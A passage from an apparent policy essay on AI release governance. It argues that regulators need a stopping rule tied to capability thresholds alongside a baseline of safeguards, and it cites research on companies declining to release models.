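Frazier's dividing line is less helpful for misuse. Data theft is an old crime, and a model that halves its cost doesn't give criminals a new ability, but it makes many more victims worth attacking. Existing laws against hacking still apply, but prosecutors usually act after the damage is done and often can't reach criminals abroad. Frazier himself treats privacy as a borderline case, where reasonable people may disagree about whether AI has created a new threat or intensified an old one.

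A baseline could also weaken a company's reasons to stop a release. If safeguards only ever increased gradually, a company could always add another filter and go ahead. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds as one of the few mechanisms that might make a company refuse to release a model. Painter has also seen thresholds lead companies to hire more safety and security staff, because executives realise that unfinished safeguards could delay a future model.

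For this reason, the policy needs a stopping rule as well as a baseline. Under that rule, a company doesn't release a model above a stated level of capability until it has shown that its safeguards are adequate for that level.

Existing thresholds don't guarantee that a company will stop either, as Astra's quick release showed. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds with margins of safety, and to monitor how close models come to them. These groups could then dispute a company's judgement before a release, instead of learning of it afterwards.

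A stopping rule and a baseline would still need the same experts, so a safety team that spends the year answering questions about its small models has less time to test the next flagship. If a regulator can properly check only one of these two requirements, it should probably choose the stopping rule, because a company can correct a weak filter on a hosted model after an incident but may not be able to undo the harm from a flagship it should never have released.
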